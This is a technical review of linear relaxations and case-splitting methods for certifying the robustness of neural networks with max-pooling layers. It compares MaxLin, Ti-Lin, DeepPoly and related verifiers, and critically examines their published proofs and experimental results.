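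The integral of an affine function over a box is its value at the midpoint m times the volume of the box, because the function's values at any two points that mirror each other across m average to its value at m. By the volume criterion, the best upper bound is therefore the one with the lowest value at m, and the best lower bound is the one with the highest.

The argument that gave the limit of 4.0 for the example window also gives the lowest possible value in general. Take two opposite corners of the box, one with x_i high and x_j low and the other with x_i low and x_j high. If x_i is not dominant, the maxima there are u_i and u_j, so at the midpoint a sound upper bound is at least

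(u_i + u_j)/2.

MaxLin attains this, because its value at the midpoint, u_j + (u_i − u_j)/2, is the same number. Ti-Lin does too, because t + (u_i − t)/2 + (u_j − t)/2 does not depend on t. Every U_t with max(u_k, l_max) ≤ t ≤ u_j attains it. MaxLin uses the largest t in this range and Ti-Lin the smallest. For the example window, only these two bounds and their mixtures have the least volume.

The same tie appears in the Ti-Lin paper's illustration, which has inputs x_1 in [−1, 1] and x_2 in [−0.6, 1.4]. Ti-Lin's formula gives x_2 + 0.8(x_1 + 1) and MaxLin's gives 1 + 0.2(x_2 + 0.6). Both equal 1.2 at the midpoint (0, 0.4).

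Xiao and colleagues present Ti-Lin as the first method with provably neuron-wise tightest bounds for max-pooling. They may well have been first, given the 2022 version of their paper. But by their own criterion, volume, MaxLin's upper bound is equally tight, and both methods use the same lower bound, so volume cannot explain why one does better than the other on a given network.

At the midpoint, either bound is tighter than DeepPoly's constant by (u_i − u_j)/2, which is 1 in the example window. This gain is zero if the two largest upper bounds are equal. MaxLin's bound is then the constant u_max, while Ti-Lin may still use sloping terms but encloses the same volume. Neighbouring values in a feature map often have similar ranges, so many windows probably gain less than the example.

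### Which input to use from below

The lower bound is simpler because the maximum is convex. No sound lower bound can exceed the maximum at the midpoint, and the input with the largest midpoint equals the maximum there. MaxLin and Ti-Lin both use this input as their lower bound. In the example window it is x_1, which is the only lower bound with the least volume. The maximum equals x_1 everywhere near the midpoint, so any other affine function that equals the maximum at the midpoint would rise above it on one side.

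DeepPoly instead uses the input with the largest lower bound, which is x_2. CNN-Cert reuses the slopes of its upper bound. When these slopes add up to 1, its lower bound is a weighted average of the inputs, which cannot exceed their maximum. Otherwise, CNN-Cert shifts the constant to keep the bound sound. In the example window, the slopes add up to 1.1, and the lower bound is 0.6x_1 + 0.5x_2 − 0.5.

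The box for x_1, x_2 and x_3 has a volume of 5 × 2 × 2 = 20, which gives the following totals.

| Method | Upper bound at midpoint | Lower bound at midpoint | Smallest value of lower bound | Enclosed volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 5 | 1 | 1 | 80 |
| DeepPoly | 5 | 2 | 1 | 60 |
| CNN-Cert | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 40 |
| MaxLin, Ti-Lin | 4.0 | 2.5 | 0 | 30 |

The true maximum averages about 2.95 over the box. On average, the lower bound x_1 is therefore 0.45 too low, x_2 is 0.95 too low, and the best upper bounds are 1.05 too high.

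Yet the bound y ≥ x_2 guarantees y ≥ 1, while y ≥ x_1 guarantees only y ≥ 0. Suppose y is the score of the true class. If the rival's score is a constant 0.8, y ≥ x_2 proves robustness and y ≥ x_1 does not. If the rival's score is x_1 − 0.5, y ≥ x_1 proves robustness, because x_1 cancels when the rival's score is subtracted from y and the margin is at least 0.5. In that case y ≥ x_2 does not prove robustness, because it only bounds the margin below by x_2 − x_1 + 0.5, which may be as low as −3.5.

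A verifier can keep the interval bound y ≥ 1 alongside the linear one, which recovers the guarantee when it needs only the range of y. This does not help when y appears in a longer expression, because back-substitution then uses the linear bound. Any weighted average of x_1 and x_2 is also a sound lower bound, so the verifier does not have to choose just one of them.

### Tightness for a block

The window's inputs are usually outputs of ReLUs that the verifier has already relaxed. In the MaxLin paper, Xiao and colleagues argue that a criterion for the pooling unit alone does not account for this. They call linear bounds *block-wise tightest* if they enclose the least volume for the activation and pooling together, measured over the activation's inputs.

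MaxLin comes with a theorem that its upper bound is block-wise tightest under two conditions. The layer before the pooling must be ReLU, and for each undecided ReLU with input z in [l, u], the verifier must use the upper bound u(z − l)/(u − l), the top edge of the triangle relaxation. The theorem does not cover the lower bound.

The published proof has a gap. It correctly reduces the volume to the value at the midpoint of the ReLU inputs, where the ReLU's upper bound equals u/2. But it then factors ½ out of the whole pooling bound, including the constant term, which is invalid. If three ReLU outputs range over [0, 5], [0, 3] and [0, 2], MaxLin's bound at (2.5, 1.5, 1) is 3 + 0.4 × 2.5 = 4, whereas the factored expression gives 2.5.

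The conclusion still holds if the pooling layer uses the exact output ranges of the ReLUs. Since u/2 is the midpoint of [0, u], the midpoint of the ReLU inputs leads to the midpoint of the pooling inputs. The argument with two opposite corners then applies as before, and MaxLin attains the least possible volume, but so does Ti-Lin. ReLUs that are always on or always off don't affect this result, because they also take midpoints to midpoints.

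This disagrees with how the two papers describe the difference. In the Ti-Lin paper, Xiao and colleagues say that MaxLin is block-wise tightest when the ReLU has the sloping upper bound, and Ti-Lin when it has the exact one. Both statements hold, but with exact ranges each method also satisfies the other's condition.

It also conflicts with a measurement in the MaxLin paper, which reports the average enclosed volume for 2×2 windows that follow an activation, using 50 inputs whose bounds were drawn uniformly between −10 and 10. MaxLin had the smallest volume with ordinary ReLU bounds, with an adaptive version whose lower slope varies between 0 and 1, and with the sigmoid. A difference is unsurprising for the sigmoid, since its linear bounds do not take midpoints to midpoints, but the two methods should have tied for ReLU.

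The lower ends of the ranges may explain it. When a ReLU is undecided and mostly on, a common lower bound is ReLU(z) ≥ z. The verifier used this bound in the two-input case from the first section, where q ≥ a + b and a + b can be −1. If the verifier computes the range of the ReLU output from that bound, it gets a negative lower end, although a ReLU output is never negative.

For three ReLUs with inputs in [−1, 5], [−1, 3] and [−1, 2], both pooling bounds equal 4.0 at the midpoint of the block when the lower ends of the outputs are correctly set to 0. With lower ends of −1, MaxLin's bound rises to 4.17 and Ti-Lin's to 4.38. Ti-Lin's rises more because it has two sloping terms, and both depend on the faulty lower ends. If this is the cause, replacing every negative lower end with 0 before bounding the window would make the two bounds equal again and take almost no computation.

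### Tightness for the whole network

Verification ultimately depends on the bound on the network's output, so a choice of linear bounds for all units is called *network-wise tightest* if no other choice gives a better output bound. The volume of a single window's relaxation does not determine whether a choice is network-wise tightest, because the output bound also depends on how the rest of the network uses the window's inputs.

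Suppose the example window's output y is the rival's score, and the true class's score depends on some of the same values. The verifier has to show that the rival's score minus the true class's score is always negative. The table gives the upper bound on this difference for two possible networks.

| Score of the true class | With 3 + 0.4x_1 (MaxLin) | With 0.6x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 1.5 (Ti-Lin) | With the constant 5 |
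|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2x_1 + 4.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x_1 + x_2 + 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 |

Both networks are robust, but MaxLin's bound proves this only for the first and Ti-Lin's only for the second, even though the two bounds enclose the same volume. In the first network, the largest difference occurs when x_1 is high, and Ti-Lin's bound is loose if x_2 is also high. In the second, the largest difference occurs when x_1 and x_2 are both low, where Ti-Lin's bound is one unit lower than MaxLin's.

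So no rule based only on one window's input ranges can pick the right bound every time. Xiao and colleagues tested a simple compromise called Hybrid-Lin, which uses MaxLin if any ReLU in front of the window has the sloping upper bound and Ti-Lin if all of them are exact. It accounts for the layer before the window but not the layers after it.

A verifier could treat t as adjustable. All values between 2 and 3 give the same volume in the example window, so a search could choose the one that gives the tightest output bound. It could adjust the weights on x_1 and x_2 in the lower bound in the same way. α,β-CROWN already optimises its pooling bounds during bound propagation, and Xiao and colleagues give this as the reason it takes longer than a verifier with fixed formulas.

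## How much do tighter pooling bounds enlarge the certified radius?

On one five-layer MNIST classifier, changing only the linear bounds for max-pooling more than doubled the average certified radius. The average l_∞ radius was 0.01288 with CNN-Cert's bounds, 0.01817 with Ti-Lin's and 0.02712 with MaxLin's. No other network in the MaxLin paper gained as much, and on the largest one MaxLin barely improved on Ti-Lin.

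### Three pooling bounds in one verifier

Xiao and colleagues compared the three bounds by building each into the CNN-Cert program and keeping everything else the same, including the linear bounds for the activations. They tested eleven ReLU networks with four to eight layers and four versions of LeNet, a small older architecture, with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh or arctan activations. For each network, they ran the bisection on ten randomly drawn test images and averaged the radii. The table gives the l_∞ results for eight of the networks.

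| Network | CNN-Cert | Ti-Lin | MaxLin | MaxLin's gain over Ti-Lin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 layers | 0.01318 | 0.01837 | 0.02083 | 13.39% |
| MNIST, 5 layers | 0.01288 | 0.01817 | 0.02712 | 49.26% |
| MNIST, 8 layers | 0.00847 | 0.01221 | 0.01666 | 36.45% |
| MNIST, LeNet with ReLU | 0.01204 | 0.01864 | 0.02093 | 12.29% |
| MNIST, LeNet with sigmoid | 0.01684 | 0.02042 | 0.02567 | 25.71% |
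| CIFAR-10, 5 layers | 0.00115 | 0.00146 | 0.00169 | 15.75% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 layers | 0.00056 | 0.00070 | 0.00085 | 21.43% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 7 layers | 0.00077 | 0.00123 | 0.00128 | 4.07% |

Across the fifteen networks, MaxLin's median gain in l_∞ radius was 56% over CNN-Cert and 16% over Ti-Lin. MaxLin also certified the largest average radius in all 30 tests with the l_1 and l_2 norms. On every network, its gain over Ti-Lin was largest for l_∞ and smallest for l_1. On the five-layer MNIST network, for example, the gain was 49% for l_∞, 36% for l_2 and 33% for l_1.

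The three methods usually took about the same time because each computes its pooling bound from a short formula. On the Tiny ImageNet network, which has 703,512 nodes, they needed about three hours per image, which probably explains the small samples. Most of the improvement on that network came from replacing CNN-Cert's bounds with Ti-Lin's, which increased the certified radius by 60%. MaxLin added a further 4.07%, which the bisection is precise enough to detect. Once the starting radius of 0.005 fails, the remaining interval has length 0.005, and 14 more halvings shrink it to about 3 × 10^−7.

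### The comparison inside ERAN

MaxLin's advantage was much smaller against 3DCertify. Xiao and colleagues made this comparison in ERAN, with DeepPoly as the other baseline. They used only the l_∞ norm and the first ten test images (50 for a CIFAR-10 network with low accuracy).

| Network | DeepPoly | 3DCertify | MaxLin | MaxLin's gain over 3DCertify | Minutes per image (same order) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
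| MNIST, Conv_Maxpool | 0.002802 | 0.003247 | 0.004544 | 39.94% | 0.54, 1.21, 0.58 |
| MNIST, 5 layers | 0.006642 | 0.007629 | 0.007948 | 4.18% | 5.40, 13.13, 5.51 |
| MNIST, LeNet with ReLU | 0.008849 | 0.010937 | 0.011225 | 2.63% | 0.14, 0.69, 0.19 |
| MNIST, LeNet with sigmoid | 0.012122 | 0.014716 | 0.014506 | −1.43% | 0.15, 1.01, 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers | 0.001065 | 0.001415 | 0.001440 | 1.77% | 24.60, 40.44, 24.89 |

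Across the eleven networks in this test, MaxLin's median gain was 24% over DeepPoly but only 3% over 3DCertify. The small gain over 3DCertify is unsurprising because MaxLin's upper bound is always one of the faces that 3DCertify examines. MaxLin's speed advantage was more consistent, with 3DCertify taking 1.2 to 5.1 times as long.

MaxLin certified a smaller radius than 3DCertify only on LeNet with sigmoid activations. The radius was 1.43% smaller, and 3DCertify took five times as long. Xiao and colleagues attribute this result to differences in weights and biases, which make verifiers perform differently across networks.

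On some networks, the choice of framework affected the certified radius more than the choice of pooling bound. MaxLin certified a radius of 0.0271 on the five-layer MNIST network in CNN-Cert and 0.0079 in ERAN. Across the six MNIST networks tested in both frameworks, the CNN-Cert radii are 1.8 to 3.4 times as large as the ERAN radii, while on the three shared CIFAR-10 networks the radii differ by at most about 7%. The tests used different images, but that probably does not explain a factor of 3.4. A radius from one framework is therefore a poor baseline for a method tested in the other.

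### Ti-Lin's results from 2025

In the 2025 Ti-Lin paper, Xiao and colleagues mostly fix ε and report certified accuracy, here the percentage of correctly classified inputs that the verifier proves robust, rather than search for the largest radius. They compare Ti-Lin with DeepPoly and 3DCertify on 18 networks, and with CNN-Cert in an appendix that uses radii. Other baselines include branch-and-bound tools and verifiers that constrain several neurons jointly. MaxLin is also a baseline, but it appears in only one accuracy table, the one for α,β-CROWN.

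The last column below gives the percentage of inputs on which the PGD attack failed, which is a ceiling for any sound verifier.

| Network | Inputs | ε | DeepPoly | 3DCertify | Ti-Lin | Attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 8 layers | 99 | 2/255 | 38.4% | 70.7% | 77.8% | 99.0% |
| MNIST, Conv_MaxPool | 81 | 2/255 | 39.5% | 50.6% | 53.1% | 93.8% |
| MNIST, Convnet_MaxPool | 96 | 10/255 | 3.1% | 3.1% | 4.2% | 71.9% |
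| CIFAR-10, 4 layers | 27 | 0.001 | 59.3% | 66.7% | 70.4% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Conv_MaxPool | 48 | 0.001 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 93.9% |

Ti-Lin's largest gains were on the eight-layer MNIST network, 39.4 percentage points over DeepPoly and 7.1 over 3DCertify. Its median gains over the 18 networks were about 4 points over DeepPoly and 2 over 3DCertify. Ti-Lin tied with 3DCertify on four networks, although Xiao and colleagues say it is better in all settings. The small test sets also make some gains look larger than they are. On every CIFAR-10 and point-cloud network, Ti-Lin verified at most one more input than 3DCertify. Its advantage in time was clearer, since 3DCertify took 1.1 to 5.3 times as long.

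A further test compared Ti-Lin with rewriting max-pooling as ReLUs. In ERAN, on the MNIST Conv_MaxPool network at a radius of 0.006, Ti-Lin verified 69.1% of the inputs in an average of 18.5 seconds, while the ReLU rewrite verified 24.7% in 645 seconds. Xiao and colleagues describe a conversion of a 2×2 pooling layer into three ReLU layers. A balanced tree of comparisons needs only two layers, so a better conversion might have narrowed the gap.

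### Point clouds

A PointNet classifies an object from a set of points on its surface. It takes the maximum of each feature over all the points, so its pooling windows can be far larger than 2×2. In the MaxLin paper, Xiao and colleagues tested five such networks on up to 100 objects at ε = 0.005. The table gives their certified accuracy.

| Points per object | DeepPoly | 3DCertify | Ti-Lin | MaxLin |
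|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 72.73% | 74.03% | 74.03% | 74.03% |
| 32 | 54.88% | 58.54% | 58.54% | 64.63% |
| 64 | 32.56% | 40.70% | 36.05% | 47.67% |
| 128 | 4.55% | 11.36% | 2.27% | 14.77% |
| 256 | 1.12% | 4.49% | 1.12% | 4.49% |

MaxLin did best or tied for best on all five networks, and its leads over Ti-Lin were largest on the 64- and 128-point networks. The 2025 results leave out MaxLin and put Ti-Lin ahead of 3DCertify on the 64-point network, reversing their earlier order. Ti-Lin verified 29.7% of the objects and 3DCertify 28.1%, a difference of one object in 64. The reversal may come from the selection of objects, and it suggests that small differences in these tables are unreliable.

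### Does MaxLin still beat Ti-Lin?

MaxLin's reported improvement over Ti-Lin is relative to the 2022 version of Ti-Lin, published by Xiao, Bai and colleagues in *Certifying Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks with Tight Linear Approximation*. The 2025 version uses essentially the same pooling formula, and its appendix lists exactly the same Ti-Lin and CNN-Cert radii as the MaxLin paper but omits MaxLin's. MaxLin therefore still has the larger radii when the verifier relies on back-substitution alone.

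Ti-Lin's claimed advantage over MaxLin comes from tests with α,β-CROWN, a verifier that splits ReLUs into cases after computing its first bounds. With up to an hour of branching, Ti-Lin verified more inputs than MaxLin on nine of 13 networks and tied on the other four. The largest lead was on the six-layer CIFAR-10 network, where Ti-Lin verified 85.7% of the inputs (12 images) and MaxLin verified 57.1% (8 images). Xiao and colleagues also plotted the bound on the score difference after each round of branching for one property. MaxLin started with the better bound, but Ti-Lin overtook it in later rounds.

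### Why less volume need not mean a larger radius

The volume of a window's relaxation is the sum of the errors in its upper and lower bounds, but back-substitution uses only one of these bounds at a time, depending on the sign of the coefficient on y. In the example window, MaxLin's relaxation has a smaller volume than CNN-Cert's only because its lower bound is tighter, so the smaller volume does not help the proof when the verifier needs the upper bound.

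The signs of the later weights also explain why a general guarantee is hard to get. The 2022 Ti-Lin paper discusses Newise, a method that gives the network-wise tightest activation bounds for monotone networks, such as those without negative weights. In such a network, an upper bound on a score uses only upper bounds all the way back to the pixels. Most networks mix positive and negative weights, so the verifier may need a pooling window's upper bound for one class and its lower bound for another.

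Volume also weights every point in the box equally, while the proof depends on the worst image in the ball. For an upper bound with a positive coefficient, the window's inputs tend to be high in the worst image. When all three inputs of the example window are at their highest, MaxLin gives the exact value of 5 and Ti-Lin gives 6. This could be why MaxLin won every test inside CNN-Cert, even though the two bounds enclose equal volumes when the input ranges are exact. It would also fit the order of the norms. An l_∞ perturbation can change every pixel by the full ε, while an l_1 perturbation must divide a fixed total among them, which makes it harder to raise several inputs together.

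The bounds on the preceding ReLUs also matter, because back-substitution inserts them into the pooling bound. Suppose a window takes the outputs x_1, x_2 and x_3 of three ReLUs whose inputs range over [−5, 5], [−3, 3] and [−2, 2]. MaxLin's upper bound on the window is 3 + 0.4x_1 and Ti-Lin's is 2 + 0.6x_1 + x_2/3. When all three ReLU inputs are 0, the true output is 0, but the triangle relaxation allows x_1 = 2.5 and x_2 = 1.5, so both pooling bounds equal 4. If the verifier splits the ReLUs but keeps the same pooling bounds, x_1 and x_2 are exactly 0 at this point, and the bounds fall to 3 for MaxLin and 2 for Ti-Lin. Ti-Lin's bound falls further because it contains two relaxed inputs instead of one, which may be why Ti-Lin overtakes MaxLin during branching.

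The measured volume of the combined activation and pooling relaxation only partly predicts the certified radius. MaxLin had the smallest volume after both ReLU and the sigmoid. It certified larger radii on the ReLU networks, but 3DCertify certified a larger radius than MaxLin on LeNet with sigmoid activations. Volume also failed to predict the results on point clouds. Ti-Lin's relaxation never has more volume than DeepPoly's for the same input ranges, yet on the 128-point network Ti-Lin verified two objects and DeepPoly verified four.

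For functions of one variable, too, bounds that enclose less area do not always certify a larger radius. VeriNet, a verifier for activations such as the sigmoid, uses the linear bounds that enclose the least area, while DeepCert's bounds enclose more. Xiao and colleagues found in 2022 that VeriNet certified larger radii in 78% of their MNIST comparisons. On a six-layer sigmoid network without pooling, however, DeepCert certified an l_∞ radius of 0.03602 and VeriNet 0.03024.

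### How strong is the evidence?

With back-substitution, MaxLin consistently certifies larger radii than CNN-Cert and Ti-Lin, but the size of the gain is uncertain. Each average comes from ten images, and the MaxLin paper does not report how much the radii vary between images. Xiao and colleagues defend the sample size by citing the CNN-Cert paper's finding that averages over ten inputs are similar to averages over 1,000. Ten images may be enough to estimate an average radius but too few to measure a difference of a few per cent between two methods. The reported gain is also a ratio of averages, so images with large radii count for more. The 45 tests inside CNN-Cert are not independent either, because each network appears three times, once for each norm.

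A large percentage increase in the radius can also be a very small absolute change. Pixel values in an 8-bit image change in steps of 1/255, about 0.0039. On the five-layer MNIST network, the l_∞ radius grew from about 3.3 steps with CNN-Cert to 6.9 with MaxLin. All the average l_∞ radii for CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet are less than half a step. A ball that small contains no 8-bit image except the original, so the gains on those datasets are useful for comparing verifiers but give almost no practical protection against l_∞ changes to stored images. The same is true of the 2025 CIFAR-10 tests, which set ε to 0.001.

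None of these experiments computes an exact radius, so they don't show how much of the remaining gap a better pooling bound could close. The PGD results give only a rough idea. On Convnet_MaxPool at 10/255, Ti-Lin verified 4.2% of the inputs, while the attack failed on 71.9%. The inputs that were neither verified nor successfully attacked may be robust, or a stronger attack may succeed on them. Even if they are robust, the proof could be failing because of the ReLU relaxations.

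Some of the 2025 test sets are also smaller than expected. Xiao and colleagues say they used the correctly classified inputs among the first 100. Five of the CIFAR-10 networks have accuracies of 68% to 76%, so each should have had around 70 test images, but they had only 12 to 29. A preprocessing error or an additional filter could have caused the shortfall, but the paper does not explain it.

Yuan Xiao of Nanjing University is the first author of all three papers. It is unclear whether another group has reproduced the results. Bai and colleagues' independent tests of CAPM on pooling networks included neither MaxLin nor Ti-Lin. A larger replication would be easy on the smallest networks, since the code is public and LeNet with ReLU took about ten seconds per image. At that speed, 1,000 images would take about three hours per method.

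## Do case splits and joint constraints recover the lost precision?

No convex relaxation of the example window alone can bring the upper bound on y below 4.0 at the midpoint, where the true maximum is 2.5. To be more precise, a verifier must divide the window into cases or use information from outside it. Case splits always close the gap eventually, but often not in the time available. Joint constraints over several units close part of it without splitting.

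### One case for each winner

In the case where x_i is the maximum, the verifier replaces the max operation with y = x_i and adds the constraint x_i ≥ x_j for every other input x_j. These constraints are linear and describe the window exactly in that case. The cases cover every possible input because some x_i always attains the maximum. A tie falls into more than one case, but each gives the same y.

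The example window, with x_4 removed, has three cases. The last column gives each case's share of the volume of the box.

| Case | x_1 | x_2 | x_3 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = x_1 | [1, 5] | [1, 3] | [0, 2] | 59% |
| y = x_2 | [0, 3] | [1, 3] | [0, 2] | 37% |
| y = x_3 | [0, 2] | [1, 2] | [1, 2] | 4% |

The midpoint (2.5, 2, 1) satisfies only the comparisons of the first case, so y is exactly 2.5 there. The comparisons also narrow the ranges. For example, x_1 cannot be the maximum if it is below 1, because x_2 is at least 1.

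In a network, a case split also narrows the ranges of the input pixels. In the earlier window, x_1 = 4v_1 + v_2 and x_2 = 4v_1 + 1 − v_2, so x_1 ≥ x_2 exactly when v_2 ≥ ½, and each case keeps only half the range of v_2. Every other window that depends on v_2 then gets tighter bounds too, and some of them may no longer need a split.

Without such help, the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of windows. If each window has three candidates, two windows have 9 combinations of winners, ten have 59,049 and twenty have about 3.5 billion. Branch and bound visits far fewer of these combinations when its bounds are tight.

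Splitting only the ReLUs is not enough for a complete verifier. Even after the verifier has fixed the phase of every ReLU, a pooling window with two positive inputs may have more than one candidate for the maximum, and the relaxation of that window still loses precision. Rewriting the maximum as ReLUs removes this problem, because every comparison in the window becomes a ReLU that the verifier can split.

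### How Planet searches for winners

Planet, the verifier from *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, uses a satisfiability (SAT) solver to choose the cases and a linear-programming solver to check whether any real input to the network fits them. The SAT solver has one true-or-false variable for each input of each pooling window, which is true if that input is the window's maximum.

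The linear program starts with a relaxation of the whole network, which includes y ≥ x_i for every input and Planet's upper bound on the maximum. When the SAT solver selects x_k as the maximum, Planet adds y = x_k. It needs no separate comparisons between inputs, because y = x_k and y ≥ x_i together imply x_k ≥ x_i.

Before each new choice, Planet checks whether the linear program still has a solution. If it has none, no counterexample fits the choices made so far, and Planet gives the SAT solver a conflict clause that forbids that combination of choices. Shorter clauses save more work because they rule out more combinations. If ten windows have three candidates each, a clause that includes the winners of all ten windows rules out one combination, while a clause that includes the winners of only two rules out 3^8 = 6,561.

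Planet uses elastic filtering to find a short clause. It adds a slack variable for each chosen unit, which allows that unit to violate its constraint, and minimises the total slack. A unit whose slack is zero did not contribute to the conflict in that solution. Planet then forbids slack for the unit that used the most, and solves again. It repeats this until the constraints without slack conflict on their own.

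Planet also infers which inputs must win given its earlier choices. Suppose the property can fail only if the output of the example window is at least 3.5. Neither x_2 nor x_3 can reach that value, so x_1 must win in any counterexample and the window needs no split. Planet can use the property even earlier, by including the conditions for a counterexample in the linear programs that compute the input bounds. These bounds then need to hold only for allowed images that could violate the property.

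Planet's upper bound on the maximum is the weak part of its max-pooling relaxation. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* presents this bound as the tightest linear constraint available, but that is true only if the inputs' upper bounds are unknown. Planet computes those upper bounds, so it may have to split pooling windows that a tighter relaxation would have handled without splitting.

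### Marabou and NNV

Marabou is a complete verifier that extends Reluplex from ReLUs to other piecewise-linear functions, including the maximum. Reluplex assigns values to all the units and temporarily allows a ReLU's output to be inconsistent with its input. It repairs these inconsistencies one at a time and splits a unit into cases only when necessary. Deferring splits also suits pooling, since many contested windows may have no effect on the property. Marabou alternates this search with bound tightening, which uses DeepPoly by default.

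NNV, a verification toolbox for MATLAB, follows sets of images through the network. It represents each set as an ImageStar, which is a central image plus a weighted sum of basis images, with linear constraints on the weights. A convolution acts on the central image and each basis image separately, so the result is exact. Because all the values in a feature map depend on the same weights, an ImageStar preserves the connections between neighbouring values, which are lost when bounding each input separately.

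NNV offers an exact and an approximate method for max-pooling. For each contested window, the exact method replaces the set with one set per candidate and adds the comparisons that make that candidate the maximum to the constraints on the weights. Ten contested windows with three candidates each can therefore turn one set into 59,049, although some of these will be empty. The approximate method keeps a single set and adds a variable for the output of each contested window. This variable must be at least as large as every candidate and no larger than the largest upper bound. At the midpoint of the example window, these constraints allow y = 5, which is no better than interval arithmetic.

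### What bound propagation gains from a split

Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN use back-substitution for each case instead of solving a linear program, which lets them process many cases at once on a graphics processor (GPU). But back-substitution uses a comparison such as x_2 ≥ x_1 only if the verifier adds it, multiplied by a nonnegative number that the verifier can then optimise.

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) describes two fast ways to use linear constraints of this kind, and both can be applied to a winner split. Suppose the inputs of the example window are pixels, and the verifier must compute an upper bound on x_1 − 0.5x_2 when x_2 wins.

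- The original ranges give 5 − 0.5 = 4.5.
- Relaxed clipping first shrinks the box. Since x_1 ≤ x_2 ≤ 3, the range of x_1 becomes [0, 3], and the bound falls to 3 − 0.5 = 2.5.
- Complete clipping uses the comparison itself. Adding x_2 − x_1, which is never negative in this case, to the expression leaves 0.5x_2, so the bound is 1.5, which is exact.

Zhou and colleagues find the best multiplier for a single constraint exactly by sorting the values at which a coefficient changes sign. With several constraints, they optimise one multiplier at a time. In one test this took 0.0028 seconds per round, compared with 2.47 seconds for Gurobi, even though they stopped Gurobi after ten iterations.

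The clipping methods were developed because most verifiers compute the bounds on the hidden units once, before branching, and then keep them. Recomputing them all in each case takes too long. For a network with three hidden layers, this could take 10 seconds per case, while updating the stored bounds over a smaller input box took 0.3 seconds. On some problems, clipping reduced the number of cases by 96%.

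Stored bounds matter for pooling because they determine which inputs can be the maximum. Suppose x_1 in the example window is the output of a ReLU, and the verifier considers the case where this ReLU is off. Then x_1 = 0 and y cannot exceed 3. The interval bound stays at 5 unless the verifier recomputes it, whereas MaxLin's bound, 3 + 0.4x_1, falls to 3 without any update. A split elsewhere in the network can therefore tighten a sloping bound even if the verifier does not recompute the window's bounds.

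### Does α,β-CROWN work on pooling networks?

In 2024, Bai and colleagues reported that auto_LiRPA, the bound-propagation library that α,β-CROWN is built on, had functions for max-pooling but did not work properly on networks that contain it. They also pointed out that the DenseNet and ResNeXt models in the library's published experiments have no max-pooling layers.

That verdict was too broad, or is now out of date. Xiao and colleagues obtained results from α,β-CROWN on a CIFAR-10 network with max-pooling in the same year, and used it again for the 2025 Ti-Lin tests. Bai and colleagues' complaint about how much computation branching takes is harder to dismiss. Even when the software runs, splitting only ReLUs leaves contested windows relaxed, so a run can end without an answer.

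Zhou and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN won the 2025 VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, and that it includes their clipping method. But the overall ranking combines many benchmarks, so a verifier can win without being the best on max-pooling. The competition results therefore don't settle whether case splits and joint constraints recover the lost precision.

### Conv-Reluplex: working backwards through the pooling layer

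In *Conv-Reluplex*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2021) try to avoid case splits in the pooling layer. Their framework passes an image through the convolutional and pooling layers and stores the resulting features. It then lets each pooled feature vary by up to δ and uses Reluplex to check the fully connected layers that follow. If Reluplex finds features that change the classification, the framework tries to construct an image that produces them.

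The first step backwards is called unpooling. It lowers any value in a window that is larger than the new pooled value α to α, and leaves the others unchanged. In the paper's example, a window contains 1, 1, 5 and 6, and α is 4. Unpooling gives 1, 1, 4 and 4, whose maximum is 4, as required.

This fails if α is larger than every value in the window. With α = 7, the window would stay at 1, 1, 5 and 6, so its maximum would be 6 instead of 7. Raising the largest value to α would fix this, but the published formula never raises a value. The rebuilt features can therefore differ from those Reluplex found, and the network may classify the rebuilt ones correctly.

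The next step inverts the convolution and its ReLU. The weighted sum of pixels corresponding to each feature must equal the feature if it is positive and be at most zero if the feature is zero. These constraints are linear, so a linear-programming solver can search for pixel values between 0 and 1 that satisfy them. If there are none, the framework discards the counterexample as spurious.

Reluplex is sound and complete for the fully connected layers, but the framework as a whole is neither sound nor complete for the robustness of the image.

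The framework's check is not sound for pixel changes because δ limits only the change in the pooled features, and nothing relates that limit to a change in the pixels. If a pixel has a weight of 10 in the convolution, changing it by 0.05 can move a feature by 0.5, which a successful check at δ = 0.2 does not cover. The framework could repair this by first proving that every image in the ball around the original produces features within δ of the stored ones. Interval arithmetic would be enough to prove this, although the resulting radius might be small.

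It is not complete because it can discard a real counterexample. Many sets of window values have the same maximum, and unpooling tries only one. In the example above, the values 0, 1, 2 and 4 also have a maximum of 4. An image might produce those values even if none produces 1, 1, 4 and 4.

When the framework does produce an image, it may be far from the original. The pixel values are bounded only by 0 and 1, and if the constraints have many solutions, the linear program chooses one by minimising or maximising the sum of the pixel values. Minimising the distance to the original image would be more useful, and with the l_∞ or l_1 norm the problem would still be a linear program.

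Xu and colleagues tested the framework on an MNIST classifier with 94.98% accuracy. For one image of a 6, Reluplex found no counterexample at δ = 0.2, but at δ = 0.3 it found features that the network classified as a 5. They then generated 200 images from each of the digits 1, 3 and 6 and trained the network further on half of them. The original network misclassified all of the other half, and the retrained network classified 99.65% of them correctly.

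The evidence that retraining made the network more robust is weaker. At δ = 0.6, the retrained network passed the check for one image of a 3 and one of a 6, both of which had failed before. But if retraining also changed the convolutional weights, it may have changed the scale of the features. If all the features became ten times as large, for example, the same δ would allow a change only a tenth as large relative to them.

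### Joint constraints

A joint constraint limits the outputs of several units together. It can exclude combinations that no input produces, even if each output is possible on its own.

Suppose two pooling windows depend on the same variables a and b, both in [0, 1]. The first outputs y_1 = max(a, b), the second outputs y_2 = max(a, 1 − b), and a proof needs an upper bound on y_1 + y_2 − a. At a = b = ½, the tightest relaxation of each window lets its output reach 1, so the bound is 1.5, while the true maximum is 1.

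The joint constraint y_1 + y_2 ≤ 1 + a closes this gap. It holds with equality at all four corners of the box, and it holds in the rest of the box because the sum of two maxima is convex.

Splitting the first window gives the same bound. If a is the maximum, y_1 = a and the expression equals y_2, which is at most 1. If b is the maximum, y_1 = b, and the bound y_2 ≤ a + 1 − b again limits the expression to 1. The joint constraint needs only one case instead of two, but the verifier has to find the right constraint first, which takes most of the computation.

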